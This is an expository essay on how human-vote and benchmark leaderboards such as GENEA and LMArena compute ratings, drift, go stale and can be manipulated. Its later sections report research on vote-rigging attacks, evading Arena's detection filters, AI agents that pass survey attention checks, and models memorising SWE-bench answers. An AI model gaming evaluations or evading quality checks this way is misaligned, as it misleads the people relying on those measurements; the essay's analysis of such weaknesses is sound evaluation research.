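GENEA calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws votes at random from the real ones to make a new set of the same size, in which some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the ratings to this set and repeats the process many times. A system's confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of its ratings.

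The width of the intervals depends on what the program draws. GENEA draws original judgments, so a clear preference is drawn as one judgment even though it counts as two wins. Treating it as two independent votes would make the intervals too narrow. One participant's 25 votes may also resemble each other, and drawing whole participants would account for that. Nagy and colleagues are inconsistent about which they drew. They say they drew single comparisons in the realism study, then say the speech study used the same method but describe drawing participants. If they did draw single comparisons, the realism intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

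Arena also used bootstrapping until July 2025, when it adopted a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. LMArena later released the ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank, which is more than 30 times faster than the old version.

On 14 November 2025, LMArena announced the rank spread, a new way to show the uncertainty of a model's rank, which rating intervals don't give directly. The spread is the range from the best to the worst rank the model could have. Arena defines the best rank as one plus the number of models whose rating intervals lie entirely above the model's own, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's own.

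ConvoFusion is listed third on GENEA, with an interval from 1071 to 1097. Only motion capture's interval lies entirely above that range, so ConvoFusion could be second. It could also be fifth, because four competitors (motion capture, Seamless, RAG-Gesture and HoloGest) have intervals that reach above 1071.

Arena also considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule declares ties too readily. Motion capture could be first or second and ConvoFusion second to fifth, so they count as tied even though their rating intervals don't overlap and motion capture is very probably ahead. An interval for the difference between two ratings is a better test. Bootstrapping provides one with almost no extra computation, since the program only has to subtract the two ratings in each repetition.

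If a leaderboard ranks 100 models with separate 95 per cent intervals, about five intervals can be expected to miss the model's true rating. Chiang and colleagues therefore note that a guarantee about the whole ranking requires wider intervals that cover all the models together.

### Choosing pairs and correcting for the choice

AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture have the widest intervals because GENEA stopped their comparisons early. This was sensible, since the upper end of AMUSE's interval is still 193 points below the lower end of the next system's. More votes would have made the rating more precise without changing the order.

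Stopping early is riskier for close pairs. Maintainers who check the votes repeatedly and stop as soon as a gap looks clear will sometimes stop when the gap is due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 200 points or more, but for a gap of 20, maintainers would need a stricter stopping rule or a fixed number of votes.

Chiang and colleagues tested a more general form of adaptive sampling, which means using the votes so far to decide which pair to show next. Their program favoured pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation based on Arena's data, it needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision, while random selection needed 6,800. The difference was small for the ratings, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200. This is probably because each rating combines votes from many pairs, so the choice of pairs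 matters less.

Showing some pairs more often than others can change the ratings as well as their precision, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe preferences perfectly. Suppose many votes have established that systems P and Q are equally good. System M beats P 80 per cent of the time but beats Q only 40 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of M's battles are against P, M wins 76 per cent overall and is rated 200 points above both. If its battles are split equally between P and Q, it wins 60 per cent and its lead is only 70 points.

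Arena's reweighting corrects for this by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often that kind of battle appears. In the example, each vote between M and Q would count nine times as much as a vote between M and P, and M's lead would be 70 points however the battles were sampled. M's rating would be less precise, though, because it would depend heavily on a small number of votes. When Arena introduced the weights, its intervals widened and more models were tied.

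Weighting all pairs equally is still a choice. If developers added nine near-copies of P to the leaderboard, M would be compared with ten models in P's style and only one in Q's, and its rating would rise again. Arena's statement that its scores are unbiased however it samples the models is therefore true only relative to the models on the site.

### When no votes connect the rounds

Ratings from different rounds can share one scale only if a chain of comparisons connects every system to every other. Suppose one round compares A with B, and the next compares C with D. Adding 500 points to the ratings of both C and D would fit the votes exactly as well, so the data can't show whether C is better than A. A program may still print ratings for all four. The gesture models that Nagy and colleagues surveyed have this problem, because too few direct comparisons connect them.

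A chain can also fail when one side wins every vote. If a new system beats the anchor 50 times out of 50, a higher rating always fits the votes slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite. The maintainers then need a stronger anchor or at least a few losses. Even a chain that connects two rounds can be unreliable. If two large rounds are joined only by 30 votes on one shared system, the position of one group relative to the other depends on those 30 votes.

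### When a model changes but its name doesn't

Pooling votes from several rounds makes sense only if each system stayed the same. Commercial chatbots can change while keeping the same name. Willison (2025) warned software developers about OpenAI's "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name for a model that tended to change without notice.

If a model wins half its battles before an update and 64 per cent after it, with equal numbers of votes, the old version was level with its opponents and the new one is 100 points ahead. The pooled rating puts the model about 50 points ahead, which is wrong for both versions. If the model is an anchor, the update also distorts comparisons between other models. In the earlier example, if K had improved by 100 points between the two rounds, B's true lead over A would be 200 points, not 100, and no one could detect the error from the votes.

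Arena's changelog records several attempts to distinguish versions of a model. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image and gave the undated name to the newest version. Scores listed under the undated name before and after that change therefore belong to different versions. Arena has also listed the image model Seedream 4 under separate names when different companies hosted it, because hosting can affect the output.

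Claude Fable 5 may be another case. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the model's scores using only that month's votes. Anthropic had suspended access to the model after its launch and later redeployed it under the same name. If the model changed in between, Arena was right to discard the earlier votes.

GENEA is much better protected here. It stores each team's motion files, so ConvoFusion's gestures in 2026 are exactly the gestures of 2025.

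### When one number can't describe a system

Giving each system a single rating assumes that preferences are consistent. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C by a wider margin. In practice, people may also prefer C to A, especially if judges notice something different in each pair, such as smoothness in one and the size of the gestures in another.

Suppose system A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 per cent of the time. A joint fit with equal numbers of votes for each pair gives all three systems the same rating, so the model wrongly predicts 50 per cent for every pair. More votes would narrow the intervals without improving the predictions. The robust intervals that Chiang and colleagues use remain valid when the model is wrong, but they measure the uncertainty of the best-fitting ratings, not how badly those ratings fit.

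Anchors make the problem worse. If A met only the anchor B in one round and C met only B in the next, comparing A and C through B would predict that A beats C 69 per cent of the time, when A actually loses to C 60 per cent of the time. Maintainers can find such failures by comparing predicted and observed win rates, but only for pairs with direct votes.

Circular preferences are an extreme case. More often, a system is better at one thing than another, as DiffuseStyleGesture is at matching speech, and an average hides the difference. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined leading models on ten public benchmarks that average scores across tasks or datasets. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one simple test, such as winning on more than 60 per cent of the tasks or keeping its lead when a few were removed. GENEA's separate results for realism and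 speech reduce this problem, as do Arena's separate rankings for coding and other kinds of prompt.

### When judges or test items differ

A common scale also requires similar judges and test items in every round. The choice of items can have a large effect. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97 per cent of the time on programming games in Python but only 53 per cent on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to rating leads of almost 600 points and about 20 points. The larger lead is imprecise because there were so few prompts, but a round with many programming questions would inflate GPT-4's rating.

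Arena faced a change of this kind in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These chats had longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena found two biases in the new votes, one towards the model on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate its size and remove it from the ratings. The terms don't remove the effect of harder prompts, which can give people good reasons to prefer a different model.

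The judges on Arena's video leaderboards have changed. Other members of its Discord community could once vote on a video, but by March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt could. Prompt writers know what they wanted to see, while other viewers may choose the more attractive video. If so, an old model and a new one could get different ratings for the same quality.

Comparing systems in pairs gives some protection against changes in judges' standards. If judges become stricter about everything, they will think less of both videos, and the vote may stay the same. But if they become stricter only about jerky movement, the gap between a smooth system and a jerky one will grow. Maintainers can look for such changes by including at least two anchors in each round and checking whether the gap between them stays constant.

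GENEA's 31-point and 34-point gaps are only weak evidence that it passes a check of this kind, because the 2026 ratings combine old and new votes, and the old ones dilute any change. If a fifth of the votes behind the 2026 gap were new, a 3-point shift in the combined result could mean a shift of about 15 points in the new votes. Fitting each round separately would be a better test, though the margins of error would be wide with fewer votes.

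The scores for fit to speech need no anchor, because participants compare each system only with a mismatched version of itself. For the same reason, the scores are less protected against differences between groups of participants. If the next group listened more carefully, every system that responds to speech could score higher, and a new model would look better than an equally good older one judged by an earlier group. Repeating the test on motion capture in each round would show whether this had happened.

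## Changing judges, careless votes and manipulation

A leaderboard based on human votes can be wrong because honest judges change their standards, some judges don't pay attention, or someone is trying to manipulate the ranking. Each problem needs its own remedy. An attention check can't detect that a careful judge has become harder to please, and re-evaluating an old system in every round doesn't stop a developer from organising votes for its own model.

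### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* separates the two explanations by analysing only battles between models that stayed the same. These models were either dated versions that developers publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, or models with published weights. The researchers excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different models from month to month. Of the 1.8 million battles in Arena's public record, this left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

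The researchers then compared each pair's earlier and later votes. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1 per cent over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. The share rose in every one of these pairs, and for the fourteen together it went from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent.

The site-wide totals did not show this. By August 2024 the average model on Arena would score about 78 per cent against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6 per cent of battles, compared with 19.4 per cent at the start, because their standards had risen about as fast as the models had improved.

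The trend also appears on easy English prompts with a single question, at 1.30 points a month, so harder prompts don't explain it. Among models whose answers kept a stable length, the share rose 1.16 points a month. This is evidence against companies having changed a fixed model's settings, which would usually change the length of its answers. Changes to Arena's interface don't explain the trend either, since the share also rose between them.

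The trend came partly from existing voters becoming harsher, not only from fussier people joining the site. Arena's record identifies voters by network address. Among the 24,508 addresses with votes spanning at least a month, the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers' first votes were also harsher by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived, perhaps because they had got used to better AI elsewhere. Meeting one strong model did not make a voter harsher in the next battle, so voters' standards seem to rise slowly.

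This is strong evidence that verdicts drifted, but weaker evidence about why. The record contains no prompt texts, so the questions may have become harder in ways that the researchers' categories miss. Voters may also have become better at spotting errors without demanding higher quality, and we can't tell from the votes whether their skill or their standards changed. The size of the total change is less certain than its direction, because few pairs stayed on the site for long. Among pairs judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

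### What cancels in a pairwise choice

Suppose a voter thinks answer A is worth 60 points out of 100 and answer B 50, and accepts anything above 40. The voter chooses A. A year later the same voter accepts nothing below 70 and so rejects both answers, but would still choose A if forced to pick one, because the threshold doesn't affect the comparison. On a scale from one to five, both answers would probably have lost marks.

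Arena's votes mostly fit this account. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The 2023 votes fit less well. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when votes were few, and recovered only partly.

Drift can still affect the ratings if maintainers count "both are bad" as a tie, as the researchers did in their own ratings. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 70 per cent of all votes pick a winner and the rest count as ties, its lead is about 83 rating points. If only 55 per cent pick a winner, the lead shrinks to about 65 points, although neither model has changed and their order stays the same. The researchers suggest asking separately which answer is better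 and whether each is acceptable.

The researchers also show how to correct the absolute verdicts. Of 18 fixed models with many votes, 17 appeared to be getting worse, and the average rise in "both are bad" was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that drift from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. A benchmark with absolute ratings could make the same correction by keeping some unchanged systems in every round. It should probably publish the uncorrected figure too, because a fall in satisfaction is still informative if people now need more from a chatbot.

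### Old voices beside new ones

Absolute scores also depend on what else people judge in the same session. Researchers in speech synthesis have measured this by repeating old listening tests. Listeners in these tests typically rate recordings from 1 to 5, and researchers publish the average, called a mean opinion score.

In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with an earlier test of 187 systems, a few of which were recordings of real speakers. They ran four new tests with samples from the same set, each time keeping roughly the better half of the systems, until 11 were left. Nobody in the original test gave the lowest mark to any sample from those 11, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave it often. One system's score fell by 1.28 points, while a professional audiobook recording's rose by 0.15.

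Listeners spread their ratings across the scale whatever range of quality they heard, though not evenly, since they still gave high marks more often than low ones. Scores fell most for the systems at the bottom of each new test, which suggests that the drops came from stronger competition rather than a general rise in standards since the original test.

Testing only good systems together can also make differences between them easier to detect. The original test had found two statistically significant differences between pairs of the 11 best systems, and the smallest new test found 25. Listeners who no longer had to reserve the bottom of the scale for very bad voices could use it to separate good ones.

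Cooper and Yamagishi also describe a study in which listeners rated three systems from a 2013 speech-synthesis competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems' scores fell by one point. The systems kept their order, but one difference between them that had been significant in 2013 no longer was.

Judges making pairwise comparisons have no rating scale to adjust, but the ranking still depends on which systems are included. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) removed the most influential model from a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. This eliminated only 6 per cent of the votes but changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by 10 places. Many of these models were already close together, and the overall order stayed similar.

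### Whether GENIE's scores could be repeated

Khashabi and colleagues chose absolute scores for GENIE, despite the risks, because they wanted to compare a system's score with any later system's. The leaderboard would work only if repeating an evaluation gave nearly the same score. To test this, they took one model's answers to 360 science questions and had three workers judge each answer. They repeated the evaluation on three different weekdays. The average scores were broadly stable, whether workers rated answers on a five-step scale or just as good or bad.

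They used the same data to compare two ways maintainers can spend a fixed budget of 360 opinions, either three on each of 120 answers or one on each of 360. Collecting single opinions on more answers gave clearly steadier results. This makes sense if a model's answers differ a lot in quality, because judging a new answer then adds more information than getting a third opinion on an old one.

The experiment covers days, but a living benchmark runs for years. If standards shifted at the rate measured on Arena, they would move by less than half a point in a week, too little for a study of 360 answers to detect, but by about 20 points in a year. GENIE uses a different measure from Arena, so its scores might have drifted more slowly. Even so, a team that entered a year later could have received a lower score for equally good work, and the weekday tests would not have revealed the problem.

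### Careless judges and AI substitutes

When each output gets only one opinion, maintainers can no longer find careless workers by looking for those who disagree with everyone else. Khashabi and colleagues had noticed that some workers answered properly at first and then clicked arbitrarily, so they hid test questions among the real tasks. One kind replaced the system's output with a correct reference answer, and the other replaced it with the reference answer to a different question, which looks plausible at a glance but is wrong.

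In a large evaluation of translation systems, these questions led researchers to remove only 5 of 88 workers, but in earlier trials such workers had sometimes completed up to half of the tasks.

Careless workers are hard to detect reliably with only a few test questions. In simulations, GENIE's detection method found all the careless workers who had answered at least 15 test questions, but only 15 per cent of those who had answered fewer than five. A stricter version found 86 per cent of those with fewer than five, but 44 per cent of the people it flagged were not careless. GENEA, which has room for only four checks in a session, is also strict and excludes anyone who fails one. A person clicking at random among five answers would pass all four about once in 625 attempts.

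For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. It passed 99.8 per cent of the quality checks in 6,000 trials. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) explains that researchers designed attention checks to catch distracted people and simple bots. An agent that follows instructions well is better suited to passing them than a tired human.

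Few participants seem to use such agents so far. According to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), fully automated agents make up at most 1 per cent of respondents on most platforms. Participants more often ask a chatbot for help, and published estimates of how many do so range from 0 to 35 per cent. The study surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, the site from which GENEA recruits, and matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 others to their Prolific submissions. It found that a small number of workers accounted for much of the AI use, and that researchers routinely approved their submissions.

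Some of the higher figures need careful reading. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This may indicate chatbot use, but people also copy text for other reasons, and they have far more reason to use a chatbot to answer an open question than to choose between two videos.

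GENEA's video format gives it some protection against AI-generated votes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment from March 2026 in which 98 per cent of Prolific participants passed an attention check based on a video, compared with 17 per cent of AI agents. GENEA's checks also appear inside videos. This protection may not last, since it depends on agents being poor at watching video. Text benchmarks such as GENIE are more exposed, because a worker can paste two paragraphs into a chatbot and copy its answer.

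Arena doesn't pay its voters, so they have no financial reason to have an agent vote for them, but they also have little reason to vote carefully. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that a random vote from a bored visitor looks the same as an honest vote between two answers that hardly differ. It suggests checking whether a user's votes together imply a ranking unlike everyone else's.

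Votes on bare greetings give some idea of how often people choose for no good reason. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found more than 1,000 Arena prompts that were just a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79 per cent of these battles, compared with 72.5 per cent across the whole dataset. Some may have preferred a friendlier reply, but the researchers think many of the choices were arbitrary.

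Random votes mostly make the gaps between models look smaller, without favouring any model. If a tenth of the votes are cast at random, a true lead of 100 points appears as about 90. In September 2025, Arena began trying to remove such votes by discarding those from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. This filter also makes deliberate manipulation harder.

### How many votes it takes to move a rank

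Someone who wants to promote a model on Arena faces two obstacles. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, and with about 190 models, any one of them appears in roughly one battle in a hundred. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) calculated that 126 votes in battles involving a model would lift it from 129th place to 128th. To encounter the model that often, an attacker would have to go through more than 10,000 battles.

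*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise a model's ranking by voting in battles between other models, because Arena fits all ratings jointly. For example, a vote against a rival just above the chosen model lowers that rival's rating and may let the chosen model pass it. In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about 10 places when the attacker used every battle, and by about 4 when the attacker used only the model's own battles. A few hundred dishonest votes could be enough for a smaller gain.

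Those figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. A real attacker would have to recognise them from their writing. Min and colleagues trained a program to do this. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, one of their two methods gained an average of five places and the other gained three.

| Study | Votes in the data | What the manipulator needs | Amount | Effect |
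|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | The models' identities | 20,000 new votes | About 10 places |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 | The power to alter stored votes | 3 reversed votes | A new model in first place |
| Fleisig and colleagues, voting | About 100,000 | The models' identities | Up to 10,000 new votes | Up to 20 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues, prompts | About 100,000 | A topic or language that suits the model | Up to 10,000 new battles | Up to 15 places |
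| Fleisig and colleagues, extra entries | About 100,000 | Permission to list more models | Up to 10 copies of a model | Up to 15 places |

Oyarhoseini and colleagues arrived at the figure of three votes by searching the full record for the votes whose reversal would do most to change the leader. An outsider can't reverse other people's votes, and in their tests randomly chosen changes hardly affected the ranking. The result mainly means that the top two models were almost level. On average, they needed about 13 times as many changes to produce a new order that was clear of the margins of error. Three altered votes would matter little to a reader who treats models with overlapping margins of error as tied.

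*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to raise a model's rank that don't require anyone to recognise a model. One is to flood the site with prompts on which the favoured model does unusually well. In the paper's data, extra battles in Hungarian raised reka-core from 33rd to 18th place. Those votes could all be honest, so a filter for suspicious voters would not catch them. The other way is to enter extra copies of a model that usually loses to the favoured model but usually beats that model's rivals. Together, the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

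These were the best results among 55 models, and many models moved much less. The amounts were also large, since 10,000 battles is about a tenth of the data. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number on the leaderboard. Moving up two or three places took up to 2,000 votes in their data, so it might take 100,000 on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than five million votes. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the test data and easier to change.

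All three teams worked with copies of old votes rather than the live ranking, so their results show that manipulation is possible, not that anyone has done it. Arena's defences would stop some manipulation. It discards conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity, which make up less than 4 per cent of votes. But Min and colleagues found that an attacker could avoid one detection method most of the time by making about a fifth of their votes ordinary ones, with little effect on the result. They also tried discarding any vote in which the losing model had been given more than a 70 per cent chance of winning. Their two methods of attack still raised a model by six and seven places, and such a filter would also discard some honest evidence that a ranking is wrong.

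Changing the rating formula does not fully solve the problem either. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by strong models. This reduced the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to 8, but slightly increased the average gain. They also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a thousand battles in Hungarian count no more than a hundred would. The maintainers would then have to judge what the leaderboard is for in order to decide how much Hungarian should count.

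### Writing for the voters

A developer can also win honest votes by training a model to write in a style voters like. If people tend to choose longer answers with headings and bullet points, a model trained on their choices will learn to produce them, whether or not the content improves. Meta attempted this with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. The style that wins also depends on who votes. Jung and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of Arena's prompts concern programming and software, so programmers' preferences have a large influence on the results.

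Arena's correction, called style control, adds the measurable differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula. It covers the length of the answers and formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. The chance that A beats B then depends on

rating of A − rating of B + style advantage of A

where the program estimates from all the votes how many points a given difference in style is worth. It can do this because a model's answers vary. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time overall, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points, but only 53 per cent of the time when their answers are equally long and similarly formatted. That corresponds to about 20 points, so the program would attribute the other 50 to style and leave them out of A's rating.

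The correction can remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary step, and headings can make instructions easier to follow. The correction also covers only what a program can count, so it can miss flattery, a confident tone and jokes, which may all win votes. The value of style also differs between tasks. In August 2025, Arena made uncorrected ratings the default on its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

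Style control doesn't prevent vote rigging. In simulations by Min and colleagues, dishonest votes still raised models by about four places on a ranking corrected for length. Vicuna-7B gained up to 13 places on that ranking, compared with 9 on the ordinary one.

GENEA's test of fit to speech avoids a similar problem because both videos show the same movement, so nobody has to estimate how much an attractive style affects the votes. Arena can't easily do the same, because a chatbot's style and content are in the same text. In GENEA's realism study, participants compare different movements, so a team could still train its model to suit the participants' taste.

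### Recruited panels and open voting sites

Vote rigging is much harder on a recruited panel, even though GENEA has far fewer votes than Arena. GENEA's first test of fit to speech used about 1,100 votes per model from 311 people, each of whom would have seen any one model only three or four times. To raise its model's score from 50 to 60 per cent, a dishonest team would need to control about 220 of those votes, or about 60 participants. The team could easily recognise its own animations, but it would have to get those participants into the study through Prolific, which advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants".

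On an open site, one person can cast many votes. In the data behind *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the most active 1 per cent of network addresses cast 22 per cent of the votes. Requiring visitors to log in and prove who they are, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest, would limit this, but it would probably also drive away many of the casual users whose opinions Arena is meant to collect. Arena's visitors also choose their own prompts, whereas GENEA's participants judge clips selected by the maintainers, so Arena's prompts could be skewed even if every voter were a real person.

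The panel's weak point is that payment gives people a reason to rush or have a machine do the work. Recruiting new people for each round doesn't keep standards from rising either, since Arena's newcomers were already harsher on their first vote. Gesture animation may be less affected for now, because most people have seen much less of it than of chatbots.

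## How test data goes stale

When a leaderboard's test data goes stale, its results no longer show how good the systems are, even if the judges are attentive and their standards stay steady. Test data can go stale in four ways.

| Kind of staleness | What has happened | Sign | Does a secret test set prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Test items or answers have entered a system's training data | The system reproduces test items, or solves some that should have defeated it | Yes, while the secret holds |
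| Adaptive overfitting | Developers have repeatedly chosen systems by their scores on the same items | The gains shrink on fresh items of the same kind | No, if developers still see scores |
| Saturation | The leading systems all do about as well as the test allows | Their scores differ by less than the margin of error | No |
| Lost relevance | The task no longer represents what people want from the systems | Good scores don't go with success at the real task | No |

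Each problem can occur without the others. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) mentions MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which the best programs reach an accuracy of about 99.87 per cent, or about 13 mistakes on 10,000 test images. Yet *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that researchers who released a new MNIST test set found no overfitting. The old scores were accurate but no longer useful for ranking the best programs.

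Keeping test data secret doesn't prevent saturation. If GENEA's maintainers recorded 108 new clips and didn't show them to any developers, the leading models would probably still come close to motion capture in realism, because viewers would still struggle to tell the models' motion from that of real people.

### Recognising each kind

The best-documented recent case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns about each task, to elicit details that could have come only from training. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced a human programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification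 number.

An earlier clue was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

SWE-bench Verified was also close to saturation, although the best score was only 80.9 per cent. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed, and 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. Those 82 tasks make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84 per cent. It could score much higher only by luck or by having memorised the answers.

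*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for saturation by measuring the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2 per cent of the range between the best and worst scores. The share is 91 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions, and 62 per cent on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. It is 100 per cent on the coding test HumanEval, but that figure is based on four models. The threshold doesn't account for the number of items in a benchmark, so it can't show whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

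A near-tie in a human study may only mean that there were too few votes. It takes about 9,600 votes on one pair of models to distinguish a true win rate of 51 per cent from an even split. If maintainers collected that many and the win rate really was 51 per cent, the test would be saturated for most purposes, since few users would care about so small a difference.

Lost relevance is harder to notice because scores can still look normal. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collects 27,723 results from 885 papers on programs that learn from networks, such as web pages and the links between them. These programs are worthwhile only if the links help. In 57.3 per cent of the papers that report results on one old dataset, Cornell, the best result known for a plain neural network that ignores the links beats every other method in the paper. Researchers still use such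 datasets. The group that includes Cornell appears in 42.4 per cent of the 2025 conference papers that use any of the five dataset groups Ritzert compares.

Cornell may never have measured what researchers thought it did. Gesture data may have the same problem. Nagy and colleagues describe BEAT, the dataset on which GENEA's is based, as a mixture of neutral conversations and emotional readings from scripts about everyday topics. They doubt that recordings like these contain enough gestures closely tied to meaning. A model could match the real speakers in every clip and still be unable to use a gesture to show how large a parcel is.

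The prompts that people submit to Arena change over time. LMArena (2025) reported a substantial increase in hard prompts, which by then made up about a third of the total. A fixed set of prompts from the site's first months would therefore become less representative of what visitors ask, even if no developer had ever seen it.

### The argument for overfitting

Of the four kinds, adaptive overfitting has the most developed theory. The argument that it spoils leaderboards has four premises:

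1. Developers see how their systems score on the test set.
2. They keep the changes that raise the score and drop the others.
3. Some of those changes help only on these particular items.
4. The resulting gains are large enough to put systems in the wrong order.

Leaderboards exist to show developers their scores, and developers have good reason to act on them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a simple attack to show how this can raise scores without improving performance on new data. An attacker who knows nothing about a set of yes-or-no questions submits many sheets of random answers. Some score above half by luck. The attacker keeps those and submits the most common answer to each question among them. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than not, so the majority answer is right more often still. The attacker would still have to guess on new questions.

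How far scores can mislead depends on the number of entries, k, and the number of test items, n. If all k systems are fixed before anyone sees a score, and the items are a random sample, the chance that any measured score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives the margin of error √(ln(40k) / 2n). For 10 systems on 108 items, the number of clips GENEA uses, the margin is √(5.99 / 216) ≈ 0.167, or about 17 percentage points either way. For 50 systems it is only slightly larger, at 19 points, because k appears only inside the logarithm.

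The calculation no longer holds once developers use earlier scores to choose new systems. In the worst case, the error then grows in proportion to √(k/n).

| Entries on 108 items | Systems fixed in advance, 95% margin | Systems chosen adaptively, √(k/n) | Adaptive, with the Ladder, (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The last two columns leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the error can grow, not how large it will be. For the random-answer attack, the factor is a little over 0.2. With 10 submissions on 108 questions, the attacker gains about 7 points, the same as from keeping the best of 10 random sheets. With 50 submissions, the attack gains about 15 points, while keeping the best sheet gains 11. Adaptive choice therefore adds little at first but becomes a serious problem as submissions accumulate. The textbook *Patterns,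 predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the worst-case guarantee is worthless once there are as many submissions as test items.

Testing every entry on fresh clips would restore the margins in the first column. That would take 1,080 clips for 10 entries and 5,400 for 50, according to the formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019).

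The formula allows for scores that vary as widely as possible, from complete failure to complete success. For fit to speech, GENEA collects about ten votes per model on each clip, and the averages vary less than that, so its true margins are probably narrower. But the 108 clips come from about 25 speakers, and a model that suits one speaker's style is likely to do well on all of that speaker's clips, so the clips are not independent. Collecting more votes on the same clips would not make them independent.

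### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, a method called the Ladder, publishes less information about scores. It compares each new submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is higher by at least a set step, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the previous best score again.

With a best score of 60 per cent and a step of 5 points, a submission that scores 63 gets the answer "60", and one that scores 66 gets "65". The developer of the first system can't tell whether it was slightly better than the leader or much worse. The random-answer attack needs that information because it collects many tiny, accidental successes. With 5-point steps, scores can rise by a whole step at most 20 times between 0 and 100, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test items. This is why the values in the last column of the table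 hardly grow between 10 and 50 entries.

A good step can be hard to choose in advance, so a second version of the Ladder uses roughly one standard error of the difference between the new system and the leader. Blum and Hardt tested it against an attack on 4,000 hidden answers. The usual method, which reports every result almost exactly, produced badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range that chance alone would explain. They then rescored 1,785 submissions to a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original, so honest competitors would have been affected very little.

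The Ladder suits contests where only the winner matters, so it would be a poor fit for GENEA, whose readers want a rating for every system. The step would also be large with only 108 clips. If two systems got different results on half of them, a step of one standard error would be about 7 points, and the leaderboard would not register a real improvement of 5 points.

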